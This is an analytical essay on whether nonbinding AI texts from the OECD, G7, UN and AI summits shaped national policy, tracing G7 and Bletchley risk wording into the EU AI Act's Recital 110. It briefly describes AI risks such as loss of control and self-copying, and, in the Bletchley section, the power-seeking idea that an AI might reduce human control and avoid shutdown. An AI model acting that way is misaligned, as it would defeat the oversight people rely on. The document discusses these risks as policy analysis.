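# Does the wording of nonbinding intergovernmental AI texts change national policy?

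## Which nonbinding AI texts are at issue, and how do they describe risk?

Soft law means written international commitments or standards that states agree to without a legal duty to follow them. It has been the main form of international agreement on artificial intelligence. Since 2019, governments have agreed on AI texts in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which has 38 mostly rich member states, and in the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies and the European Union. They have also done so in the United Nations system and at a series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The texts range from warning of catastrophe to barely mentioning danger. People who fear catastrophe from advanced AI have often hoped that a stark enough warning, signed by enough governments, would lead those governments to pass laws or set up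 bodies that test AI models. Whether any wording has had this effect depends partly on what the texts contain and what kind of commitment they are.

The OECD is unusually explicit that its AI Principles are not legally binding. A note attached to the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the principles' formal name, explains that Recommendations have no legal force, unlike Decisions of the OECD's governing Council, which bind every member that does not abstain. A Recommendation represents "a political commitment", and the governments that adhere to it are expected to "do their best to implement" it. The Council told one of its committees to report on implementation within five years of the latest revision and at least every ten years after that, but governments face no penalty for a poor record.

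*Shaping the Future of AI* (2025), from K4DD, a British research programme on development and diplomacy, gives the usual reasons for governments to prefer soft law to a treaty: it is quicker to agree and easier to adapt, and more governments are willing to join because breaking it carries no built-in penalty. The OECD did move quickly. Its expert group first met in September 2018, and ministers adopted the Principles the following May. When the definition of an AI system looked out of date in 2023, a committee approved a new one on 16 October and the Council adopted it on 8 November. The nearest binding counterpart is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights and democracy, which opened for signature in September 2024. By March 2026, the EU and 18 countries had signed it and none had ratified it, according to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues,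 2026).

The same researchers think the lack of legal obligation has limited what nonbinding texts achieve in practice. The texts' influence is also hard to trace, because a signature is weak evidence of what a government means to do if signing has no consequences for it.

### The principles, codes and resolutions

The OECD AI Principles were the first intergovernmental standard on AI. More than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society worked out their scope, government officials on the OECD's digital policy committee drafted the text, and ministers adopted it on 22 May 2019. The OECD Council revised the definition of an AI system in November 2023 and the rest of the text in May 2024, mainly to deal with generative AI. The 47 adherents reported in Digital Watch's *OECD updates its AI Principles* are the 38 OECD members, eight other countries and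 the EU. The text's five recommendations on national policy are for governments, while its five principles are for both governments and "AI actors", meaning the organisations and people who deploy or operate AI.

UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural organisation, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. It is mainly for governments, which UNESCO asked to apply it voluntarily through legislation or other measures, but it also offers ethical guidance to companies. Golpayegani and colleagues count 193 countries as backing it. K4DD calls UNESCO "unquestionably the most influential actor" in the field, partly because of that number. That conclusion seems hasty, because UNESCO's General Conference adopts a recommendation for the membership as a whole, so the figure reflects the size of UNESCO more than the commitment of any one government.

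The G7's main text, the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, offers "voluntary guidance" to the companies and laboratories that build the most advanced models. G7 leaders issued it in October 2023 under Japan's presidency. It lists 11 actions, from testing before release to protecting personal data, and explicitly builds on the OECD Principles. The G7 presented it as a stopgap for developers to follow "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". Countries outside the G7 can join a Friends Group that supports the wider Hiroshima process. By August 2026 the group had 69 countries and the EU as members, according to 春夏冬 (2026), *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*.

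Two texts came from the UN General Assembly in 2024. The first was a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems for sustainable development, which the United States introduced. The Assembly adopted it by consensus on 21 March, its first resolution on AI, according to *联合国大会通过首个有关人工智能的决议* (王, 2026), a reposted news dispatch from the day of the vote. The second was the Global Digital Compact, adopted in September as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. The Compact covers digital policy in general, and its AI section calls for an international scientific panel and a regular global dialogue on AI governance. Both texts are mainly for UN member states.

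### The summits, and the texts of 2026

A summit declaration is looser than any of these, because one host government convenes the meeting and leads the drafting, and no permanent organisation checks on the result. The strongest risk wording nevertheless came from a summit, in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed to it along with the EU, and New Zealand joined a year later. The declaration mostly covers what governments should do together on "frontier" AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, but it also states that the developers of these models have a particularly strong responsibility for safety.

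Three more summits followed and serve as comparison cases here. South Korea hosted the second in Seoul in May 2024, where governments issued texts and a group of companies made separate safety commitments. At the third, in Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the joint statement. India hosted the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026. The official names suggest a shift in emphasis, from the AI Safety Summit to the AI Seoul Summit, the AI Action Summit and the AI Impact Summit.

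In June 2026, G7 leaders meeting in Evian, France, included a short passage on AI in their *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026). In September, Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries had joined at its launch, according to *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the number at 21 countries and the European Commission.

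The G7's digital ministers met online on 20 October, and the French chair issued a statement on the security of frontier models. On 9 November, the leaders of six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) signed the Paris Call, reproduced in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and four civil society groups also signed. The Paris Call is unusual among these texts in being addressed to its own signatories, both public and private.

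UN members no longer had the consensus of 2024. In late November, a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, as reported in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The draft would affirm the UN's role in discussing non-military uses of AI in development, and also addresses support for the scientific panel and the global dialogue. The dispute was more about procedure and mandates than about how dangerous AI is. Ireland, speaking for the EU, objected that the draft tried to influence a separate UN process before substantive talks had started. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural.

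### From "potential risks" to catastrophe

Risk wording means the words a text uses to describe what could go wrong. The table lists one phrase from each of seven texts, ordered roughly from mild to strong.

| Text | Date | Risk wording | Published or reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evian leaders' statement | June 2026 | "potential risks arising from artificial intelligence" | G7 |
| OECD AI Principles | 2019, revised 2023 and 2024 | "unreasonable safety and/or security risks" | OECD |
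| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | September 2026 | "serious risks to safety and security" | President of the Republic of Finland |
| Hiroshima Code | October 2023 | "a chain reaction with considerable negative effects" | G7 |
| G7 digital ministers, chair's statement | October 2026 | unintended behaviour that could lead to loss-of-control scenarios (from the Japanese) | 春夏冬 |
| Paris Call | November 2026 | "model misalignment, including loss of control" | Prime Minister of Canada |
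| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | UK government |

UNESCO based its Recommendation on four values, including human dignity and a flourishing environment. The General Assembly's 2024 resolution warned of risks such as discrimination, wider digital divides and damage to human rights, and listed accidents and malicious actors last. The Global Digital Compact describes risk in much the same way. Of the later summit texts, Seoul's was closest to Bletchley's. Ministers in Seoul described severe risks, including help with chemical or biological weapons and systems that evade human oversight. The Paris statement of 2025 and the New Delhi declaration devoted more space to access and economic development.

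The middle of the ranking is debatable, because the phrases describe different things. "Catastrophic" describes only the size of a harm, while "loss of control" describes only a cause, which is that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. The Bletchley text includes both, since an earlier sentence mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The Hiroshima Code indicates scale by describing an event whose effects could reach "up to an entire city", which is a large disaster by most standards but much smaller than what the people most worried about AI have in mind.

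Mild wording also does not prove that governments were unconcerned. The Evian statement has the weakest phrase in the table, yet on 12 June 2026, five days before leaders issued it, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two frontier models on national security grounds, and the company shut them down worldwide. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) describes how that order made dependence on American AI a leading topic of the discussions. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attended a working session with the leaders. The statement mentions almost none of this, perhaps because it was about economic growth and its AI passage mostly assigned tasks to finance ministers and central banks.

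### Describing, obliging and defining

Wording can describe a danger, oblige someone to act, or supply a definition or list for others to copy. It can easily do one of these without the others, and much of the confusion about the influence of these texts comes from treating the three as one.

Obligation wording is the set of verbs that show how firmly a party promises to act. In the Bletchley Declaration, the governments "resolve" to cooperate, but on the specific risks of frontier AI they promise only to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", which lets each government decide whether action is needed. The declaration therefore commits its signatories to rather little, although it has the most alarming description of risk. The September 2026 call opens with an unremarkable phrase about risk, but Stanciuc reports that the leaders want mandatory testing of frontier models, which the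 call itself does not impose, and raise the possibility of an international oversight body.

Who makes a commitment also matters. Most of the Hiroshima Code tells developers what they "should" do or "are encouraged" to do. In places it uses firmer wording, such as "organizations commit to devote attention to" a list of risks, but the G7 governments wrote that sentence, and it commits a company only if the company later endorses the Code. The Code's only "must" refers to duties that states already have under human rights law. The signatories of the Paris Call write "we commit" about themselves. They agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their model evaluations in a standard format, which an outsider could check.

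A reusable definition works differently, because it can have an effect without alarming anyone or requiring a promise. Officials drafting a law must state what it applies to, and a definition that dozens of governments have already accepted saves them work and argument. The clearest case is the OECD's definition of an AI system as a "machine-based system" that works out from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, whether or not anyone has spelled out its objectives. The OECD promotes its definitions as a way to "underpin and encourage international interoperability", meaning to help different countries' rules fit together. The Hiroshima Code offers a similarly reusable list of seven risks, covering weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking, physical safety and critical infrastructure, models that copy themselves or train other models, bias and privacy,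 threats to democratic values, and the risk of a chain reaction. EU lawmakers later drew on this list for the AI Act.

The Bletchley Declaration warns of "catastrophic" harm but gives no number of deaths or sum of money above which a harm counts as catastrophic, so legislators who wanted to regulate catastrophic risk would have to set the threshold themselves. It also describes frontier AI as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", a standard that changes every few months and that no company could use to tell whether a law applied to it.

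Practical wording does spread, at least from one nonbinding text to another. The OECD Principles call for traceability "in relation to datasets, processes and decisions", and the Hiroshima Code repeats the phrase almost word for word. The Code's first action calls on developers to identify, evaluate and mitigate risks before and throughout a model's time on the market. Three years later the G7 digital ministers discussed measures in the same terms, in a statement that names the Hiroshima process as its foundation. Such distinctive shared wording is a textual trace, meaning a sign that one document drew on the other or that both drew on a common source. The October 2026 statement and the Paris Call contain another. Both say, in effect, that frontier models cross borders in their development, deployment and impact, so their opportunities and risks are inherently global. France chaired the meeting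 that produced the statement and hosted the one that produced the Call, so French officials most likely reused their own sentence.

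## What would count as evidence that a text changed a policy?

When French officials reuse a sentence in two documents, the match shows that the documents are related, but not that either changed what any government did. Researchers in other fields have faced this problem for decades in studying diffusion, the spread of a policy from one government or organisation to others, and have learned to be suspicious of claims that it occurred. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in *Introduction*, their overview of how free-market policies and democracy spread in the late twentieth century, start by assuming that each government decided alone, for domestic reasons, and look for evidence strong enough to reject that assumption. This seems a sensible starting point for AI too. If a government signs a declaration and passes an AI law two years later, the first guess should be that it would have passed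 the law anyway.

### Four tests, from weakest to strongest

The easiest thing to check is whether the text came before the policy. Timing can rule out influence but does little to establish it. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) compares 74 national strategies. Eight date from 2017 or 2018, so the OECD Principles of May 2019 can hardly have shaped them. Another 18 date from 2019, more than from any other year. This peak is weak evidence of OECD influence, because a national strategy usually takes months to write and governments had probably begun many of the 18 before ministers adopted the Principles.

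Distinctive shared wording is better evidence, because it is hard to explain as chance. *Transnational diffusion* (Gilardi 2012) describes an extreme case in which Venezuela copied Mexico's tax blacklist so literally that the Venezuelan law referred to the wishes of the Mexican legislature. Mexico's list had included Venezuela, so Venezuela blacklisted itself. Few AI laws will contain such an obvious copying error, but a long list of risks in the same order, or an unusual phrase, would still be good evidence of copying. Shared terms such as "transparency" and "accountability" would not be, because they are common in writing about AI.

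The absence of a text's wording from a law does not prove that the text had no influence. Gilardi reports political scientist Kurt Weyland's distinction between a model, which is one specific way to organise a programme, and a principle, which only gives a direction. Governments tend to copy models with few changes but adapt principles heavily to local conditions. Most of the AI texts at issue here consist of principles, so a law influenced by one may contain little of its wording.

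The evidence is stronger still if officials or drafters cite the text as a reason for what they did. The best citations are in records made while the decision was still open, such as committee minutes or notes on successive drafts. A reference in a preamble or a minister's speech is easy to add and may be an afterthought. Officials also have motives to exaggerate outside influence. Gilardi notes that governments have used pressure from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank to push through unpopular reforms that they wanted anyway. He also quotes the Dalai Lama's envoy, who said that some other governments used President Obama's postponement of a meeting with the Dalai Lama as an excuse to avoid irritating China themselves. A minister who says "we must do this because of our international commitments" may be doing something similar.

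The strongest test is whether the policy would probably have been different without the text, which nobody can observe directly. Starke (2013), in *Qualitative methods for the study of policy diffusion*, recommends approaching this by combining case comparison, process tracing (following one decision step by step through its records), and explicit reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. For an AI law, this would mean finding out what the government planned before the text existed, whether a draft changed after the text appeared, and what similar governments that had not signed it did.

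A text might change the definition in a law without affecting the decision to legislate, or bring forward by a year a policy that was going to happen anyway. Both would be real effects, though much smaller than "the declaration led to the law" suggests. A text might also meet some of the tests and not others. For example, a minister might come home from a summit with a new idea and put it into law in entirely different words, so the text would have made a difference without leaving any trace in the law's wording.

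### Uploading, common causes and selection

Even a close match between an earlier text and a later policy has at least three explanations in which the text changed nothing.

A national policy may resemble an international text because of uploading, in which a government gets its existing policy or wording written into that text. Pasqua's *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance* traces the EU AI Act's requirements on transparency, accountability and fundamental rights to ethics guidelines that the EU's own expert group drew up in 2019. If a G7 text from the intervening years called for the same things, its resemblance to the Act might only show that European officials had brought their own ideas to the G7. Someone who compared only those two texts would get the direction of influence backwards. Finding the earliest dated version of the wording, wherever it appears, helps avoid this mistake.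 EU lawmakers also drew on the Hiroshima Code's list of risks, so influence can run in both directions within one law.

A second possibility is a common cause. Maggetti and Gilardi (2016), in *Problems (and solutions) in the measurement of policy diffusion mechanisms*, compare it to rain, which makes people open their umbrellas at the same time without copying one another. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 was a common cause of this kind. Generative AI was the main reason for the OECD's 2024 revision of its Principles, and Faveri and Bhasin give it as one reason governments published more strategies. An AI law from 2025 would therefore come after the revised Principles and resemble them even if its drafters had never read them. Ideally, one would compare governments that had the same experience of ChatGPT but different exposure to the text. This is difficult because ChatGPT reached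 nearly everyone at once and the governments most interested in AI tend to sign most of the texts.

Governments may promise actions because they already plan to take them. Crediting the promise for those actions is an error called the selection effect. Suppose a government approves the budget for a body to test AI models, then signs a declaration in favour of testing. If the body opens a year later, an evaluator would be correct to record that the government kept its promise, even though the declaration did not cause the body to open.

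The classic statement of this problem is about treaties. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) argues that high compliance may mean only that the parties agreed to very little. States choose which treaties to make, and most treaties require only "modest departures" from what states would have done without one. The paper accepts a group of scholars' finding that states mostly comply with the treaties they sign even though violations are rarely punished, but it rejects their conclusion that enforcement matters little.

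Downs and colleagues use the analogy of a school board member who wants to show that rehearsals waste money. She attends concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, and in a neighbouring district that has cut none, and counts about the same small number of mistakes in both. But her own orchestras may have switched to easier music without her noticing, playing Haydn instead of Mahler, so she can't judge the effect of the cuts without knowing how hard the pieces were. For treaties, the equivalent of difficulty is what they call depth of cooperation, which is how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

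By this measure, several famous agreements look shallow. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of launchers for long-range land-based missiles when the United States was building none, and let the Soviet Union finish those it had started. Most of the cuts in emissions covered by the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, came before ratification. Downs and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect shallow agreements. In their model of two countries that both start with tariffs of 100 percent, as the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. Countries that cannot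 punish each other will therefore tend to agree only on small changes.

The argument has limits. Downs and colleagues concede that the arms treaties at the end of the Cold War made deep cuts without strong enforcement, although the collapse of the Soviet Union makes it hard to know what would have happened without them. Soft law also differs from the agreements they studied, because governments can endorse an ambitious nonbinding text and then ignore it. But when governments carry out nearly everything in a nonbinding text, there is more reason to suspect that they promised little than there would be with a treaty. Without an estimate of what members were already planning to do, for instance, high G7 compliance scores are weak evidence that a text changed policy.

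### How policies spread, and the traces they leave

A text could change a policy by different routes, and each route should leave different documents as evidence. Simmons and colleagues distinguish four routes: coercion, competition, learning and emulation.

Coercion means that a powerful government or organisation changes the incentives of a weaker one, as when the IMF attaches conditions to a loan or the EU requires reforms of a country that wants to join. The evidence would be a loan agreement, trade deal or list of accession requirements that names the AI policy, with adoption soon afterwards. Simmons and colleagues would also want proof that whoever applied the pressure favoured the policy. Since the AI texts carry no penalties, a clear case of coercion would be evidence of the lender's or trading partner's power more than of the text's influence. Maggetti and Gilardi do not count coercion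 as diffusion, because they reserve the term for policies that spread without a central actor coordinating them. In a softer form of coercion, dominant countries settle on a standard, such as the Basel Accord in finance, which can leave smaller countries with little practical choice but to join in. An OECD definition might spread partly in this way.

In competition, a government follows its rivals for investment or exports. Gilardi illustrates this with treaties that protect foreign investors. A country that sells coffee to Europe is more likely to sign one if other countries that sell coffee to Europe have done so, but not if the other signatories sell steel to North America. For AI, evidence of competition would be lobbying letters and economic assessments that name particular competitors and describe their laws. These documents would probably contain fewer mentions of summit declarations,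 since a declaration does not move investment until someone turns it into rules.

Learning means using other countries' experience to estimate what a policy will do. When Switzerland was debating smoking bans, a leading newspaper there argued that if Italy had managed one without much trouble, it should be easy for the Swiss. Officials who learned this way would leave evaluations and figures on results, and countries would tend to adopt policies that had succeeded abroad. A new AI text has no results to study, so learning is an awkward explanation for its influence. Officials could at most learn from the expert work behind the text, or later from countries that had put it into practice. Learning can also make policies diverge, as Starke points out, when one government copies a foreign policy and another studies it and decides against it.

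Governments engage in emulation when they adopt a policy because it is what a respectable state is supposed to have, whether or not it works. Simmons and colleagues cite research finding that many countries ratified international labour treaties guaranteeing welfare rights, but ratification led to higher welfare spending only in developed countries. An AI policy adopted through emulation would probably use general language from a prestigious text, refer to that text prominently, and include little funding or enforcement power. Emulation is the most natural way for soft law to spread, since an international declaration mainly offers approval. It is also the most likely to lead governments to copy the wording without acting on it.

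Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons studied the spread of free-market policies. They found strong support for competition and emulation as mechanisms, and concluded that fully rational learning demands more information than governments have. Other researchers might have labelled the same data differently. Maggetti and Gilardi reviewed 114 articles on diffusion and found that scholars often used the same indicator to measure different mechanisms. For example, membership of the same organisation, a common indicator, could mean that members share norms, that they exchange information, or neither. Similar AI policies in two OECD countries are therefore a reason to investigate whether a text influenced them, but only weak evidence that it did.

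### Why similar policies are weak evidence

The study by Faveri and Bhasin shows that governments can agree widely without any evidence of what produced the agreement. They searched 205 countries and found 95 with a national AI strategy. After excluding strategies that were inaccessible or not in English, they read the remaining 74, along with regional strategies from the EU, the African Union and the Nordic-Baltic countries, and recorded which goals, approaches and principles each contained.

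Of the 74 strategies, 71 included support for national AI research, 68 included ethical AI use, 61 included building capacity, and 59 included becoming an AI leader. Governments continued to differ on other matters. Only 23 strategies included human rights as a goal, and fewer than 30 encouraged public consultation or focused on legislation and regulation.

The pattern fits national self-interest at least as well as it fits a common source. The first two numbers could reflect OECD influence, since the OECD Principles call for both investment in AI research and trustworthy AI. But almost any government that wants an AI industry will fund research whether or not the OECD recommends it, and "ethical use" is broad enough to include privacy, transparency and trust. The OECD Principles also call for respect for human rights, which far fewer strategies adopted as a goal, although the study counts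 rights separately when a strategy lists them as a principle. The study also marks items only as present or absent, so a passing sentence counts the same as a funded programme.

Faveri and Bhasin do not claim to have found influence by any global organisation. They mention the OECD mainly as the keeper of a catalogue of more than 1,000 policy initiatives. They associate the convergence with the early strategies of Canada, China and Finland, all from 2017, but they do not test this and describe the causal mechanisms as "underexplored". They do suggest that the African Union's strategy served as a template for its members, many of which had little capacity to develop AI policy alone. This is plausible and worth checking in the drafting records, but it is also inferred from similarity. The EU comparison shows that similarity does not establish the direction of influence. The EU strategy in the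 study dates from 2025, after most of the national strategies that resemble it, but it grew out of a 2018 plan. Influence could therefore have run from Brussels to the members, from the members to Brussels, or both.

Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, faced the same problem with more concrete documents, the public registers in which governments list the AI systems they use. They checked which of 23 types of information each register recorded. If governments were copying whatever template was current, registers from around the same time should be more alike. Pairs that started within two years of each other had an average similarity of 0.540 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.504 for pairs further apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All of the registers recorded the system's name and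 the organisation responsible for it, but governments would probably include these even without copying each other. Das and Guha conclude that similarity "alone cannot establish borrowing". To identify how a policy spread, they would want evidence of contact, such as a copied template, technical assistance, or records of how policymakers made their design decisions.

Commentary on AI governance often sets a lower standard. Pasqua supports the claim that the OECD Principles have real influence by noting that the OECD's catalogue lists more than 900 national policies and initiatives, in over 80 countries, "aligned with" the Principles. But "aligned" only means similar. A policy might be consistent with the Principles because its drafters followed them, because its government helped write them, or because few governments would oppose trustworthy AI. Pasqua also points out that national strategies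 cite the Principles, which is stronger evidence. Tracing a sample of fifty listed policies back to their first drafts would give better evidence of the OECD's influence than counting all 900.

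## Did G7 and Bletchley wording enter the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has been in force since August 2024. It is the best case for this kind of tracing because drafts from the last weeks of its negotiation are public, and one passage is too close to two international texts to be a coincidence. The passage is in a recital, one of the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that explain its purpose and guide its interpretation but create no duties by themselves.

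Recital 110 of the EU AI Act is about systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose AI models. It first lists harms such as major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and damage to democratic processes. It then lists eight risks that "international approaches have so far identified the need to pay attention to", without naming those approaches. Seven of the eight match the list in the G7's Hiroshima Code, in the same order, and the other matches a clause of the Bletchley Declaration.

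An earlier version of the list is in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, which the Biden administration published in July 2023 to record voluntary commitments by several AI companies. The table compares the wording.

| Risk | White House, July 2023 | G7, October 2023 | Recital 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | not in the list | Not in the G7 list. Bletchley, November 2023: "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
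| Weapons | "Bio, chemical, and radiological risks" | "Chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear risks" | "chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear risks" |
| Stages of weapons work | "development, design, acquisition, or use" | "development, design acquisition, or use" | "development, design acquisition, or use" |
| Hacking | "Cyber capabilities" | "Offensive cyber capabilities" | "offensive cyber capabilities" |
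| Physical systems | "the capacity to control physical systems" | "control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure" | "control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure" |
| Self-copying | "make copies of themselves" | "making copies of themselves", "or training other models" | "making copies of themselves", "or training other models" |
| Bias | "bias and discrimination" | "harmful bias and discrimination" | "harmful bias and discrimination" |
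| Disinformation and privacy | not in the list | "the facilitation of disinformation or harming privacy" | "the facilitation of disinformation or harming privacy" |
| Chain reaction | not in the list | "a chain reaction with considerable negative effects" | "a chain reaction with considerable negative effects" |

The best evidence of copying is the errors the two texts share. The G7 Code omits the comma that the American version has after "design", so two separate stages of weapons work read as "design acquisition". The recital omits the same comma, so EU drafters almost certainly worked from the G7 version rather than the American one. They also kept the G7's odd phrase "an entire domain activity", and introduced a new error by omitting "which" from the entry on hacking. This is the same kind of evidence as Venezuela's copy of the Mexican blacklist, on a much smaller scale.

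A leaked draft is even closer to the G7 Code. The recital in the European Commission's *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), from 6 December, has "devote attention", the same verb as the Code, which was later changed to "pay attention". The draft also has a stray "such" in "international approaches such have so far identified". It may be left over from a deleted phrase that began "such as" and named the texts, though this is a guess.

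The obligation to pay attention to the listed risks was worded more weakly in each successive text, even though the last was a binding law and the earlier ones were voluntary. In July 2023 the companies undertook to "give significant attention" to the risks when they tested their models. The G7 wrote that organisations "commit to devote attention" to them "as appropriate". The AI Act's recital mentions only a "need to pay attention" and doesn't specify who must do so.

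### How an American list became an international one

The companies' first commitment was to do red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. The White House document lists five areas to test: weapons, hacking, the effects of connecting a model to other systems and tools, self-replication, and societal risks such as bias. In the same document, the administration said it would work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct". Three months later, the G7 issued a code that lists the same five areas in the same order.

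The G7 governments also added nuclear weapons to the list beside biological, chemical and radiological ones, and interference with critical infrastructure beside control of physical systems. They extended the entry on models that copy themselves to cover models that train other models, presumably because such a model could produce untested successors. They wrote a new entry on disinformation, privacy and democratic values. The last addition, the chain reaction, differs from the others because it describes how far the damage from an event might spread without specifying what the AI system would have done to start it.

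Parts of the list may be older than the White House document. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) summarises the safety report that OpenAI published with GPT-4 in March 2023, which lists risks including the spread of weapons, cybersecurity, "interactions with other systems" and risky emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour that nobody trained the model for. The overlap is mostly in topic, so it is weak evidence of copying. But OpenAI was one of the companies that made the July commitments, and the companies could plausibly have offered the White House a list of risks they were already testing for.

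The phrase "international approaches" slightly overstates how international the list's origins were. Most of the list began as an agreement between the US government and companies based in the United States. The United States then brought it to the G7, and the EU took it from the G7.

### What the Bletchley negotiators took out

The clause about control has a different history. Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable of catastrophic harm*, reported on a draft of the Bletchley Declaration dated 16 October 2023, about two weeks before the summit. In that draft, the British government proposed to warn of a loss of control in which AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control". This describes power-seeking, the main worry of many people who fear an AI catastrophe. They argue that a system with almost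 any goal might try to gain influence and avoid being switched off, because both would help it reach the goal.

The final Declaration has no such clause. It refers instead to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", where alignment means getting an AI system to do what people want. Readers who know the argument about power-seeking can find it in this phrase, but the phrase applies equally well to a customer service chatbot that ignores its instructions.

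The negotiators softened the surrounding text too. The draft attributed "the most significant" risks of frontier AI to misuse and problems of control, but the final wording is "substantial risks may arise". They also changed "dangerous capabilities" to "capabilities that cause harm". There is no record of which governments asked for these changes. Milligan and Deutsch's source thought Britain was close to a final version by 19 October, so at least some of the softening probably came late.

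The final text still included the word "catastrophic", in a sentence that hardly changed from the draft. A commenter on *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gave the wording "maybe B+" and noted that it "stops short of mentioning or directly alluding to AI takeover". That seems fair, since governments agreed that the harm might be catastrophic but removed the draft's only description of an AI system causing it by its own actions.

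EU drafters copied the Bletchley Declaration's clause about control word for word but left out "catastrophic", which appears three sentences later in the same paragraph. The word is also missing from the leaked draft of 6 December, so it was not cut at the last minute. The drafts do not explain the omission. The drafters may have thought that "major accidents" and "serious consequences to public health and safety" already covered the point, or found the word too alarming for a law.

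If the British clause had stayed in the Bletchley text, the recital might well contain it, because the drafters closely copied the wording they did use. An EU law would then include a statement that AI systems may try to reduce human control. But the drafters left out "catastrophic", so they might have left out this clause too.

### Did the EU upload some of this wording itself?

The EU takes part in the G7 and was a party to the Bletchley Declaration, so its officials helped negotiate both texts. EU legislators later treated the texts as international, but some of the wording they borrowed could have come from the EU itself.

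The Hiroshima Code's vocabulary shows signs of EU influence. In the White House document, American companies promised to test models before "major public releases". The G7 asked for testing before "deployment and placement on the market", and placing a product on the market is a standard concept in EU product law. The Code also singles out "systemic risks", a term the White House document does not use. The EU had used it in the Digital Services Act, its 2022 law on online platforms, which requires the largest platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services. Kutterer identifies that law as one of the models for the AI Act's rules on powerful AI. The idea of systemic risk therefore probably reached the AI Act directly from earlier EU law, and the G7 may have taken it from the same source.

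The phrase "an entire domain activity" is a smaller clue. It reads like a poor translation of the French *domaine d'activité* (field of activity), which would fit a drafter from France, Canada or the Commission. With that many candidates, the phrase doesn't prove who drafted it.

Milligan and Deutsch report that the EU wanted the Bletchley summit's approach to match its own AI legislation, including a focus on cyberattacks and on advanced systems that escape control. EU officials were therefore already concerned about loss of control in October 2023, before any government had signed the Declaration, so they are unlikely to have learned of the danger from it. Their concern does not show that they wrote the clause, because the British draft already contained "potential intentional misuse or issues of control", and any delegation could have supplied the words about alignment with human intent.

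So the EU very likely supplied some of the legal vocabulary. But the specific risks in the Hiroshima list look more American than European, except for the entries on privacy and democratic values.

### What the recital can do in law

The EU's Court of Justice has long held that recitals have no binding force and cannot justify departing from a law's provisions. They can still influence how people understand those provisions. According to the guide *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, "authorities and courts read the articles in their light". How much Recital 110 matters therefore depends on the articles around it, and none of these contains the G7 list.

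Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must be able to spread at scale and must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Under Article 51, a model is classified as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train it. Article 55 requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate possible systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against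 cyberattack.

If a model above the threshold could copy itself onto other computers, its developer might argue that this is not a systemic risk and needs no assessment. The Commission could cite Recital 110 as evidence that legislators had this kind of risk in mind, but it would still have to show that the risk met the definition in Article 3(65). Nor could the developer avoid assessing some other danger just because the recital omits it, since the recital's list is explicitly incomplete. The list makes some arguments easier and others harder, but the duty to assess systemic risks would exist without it.

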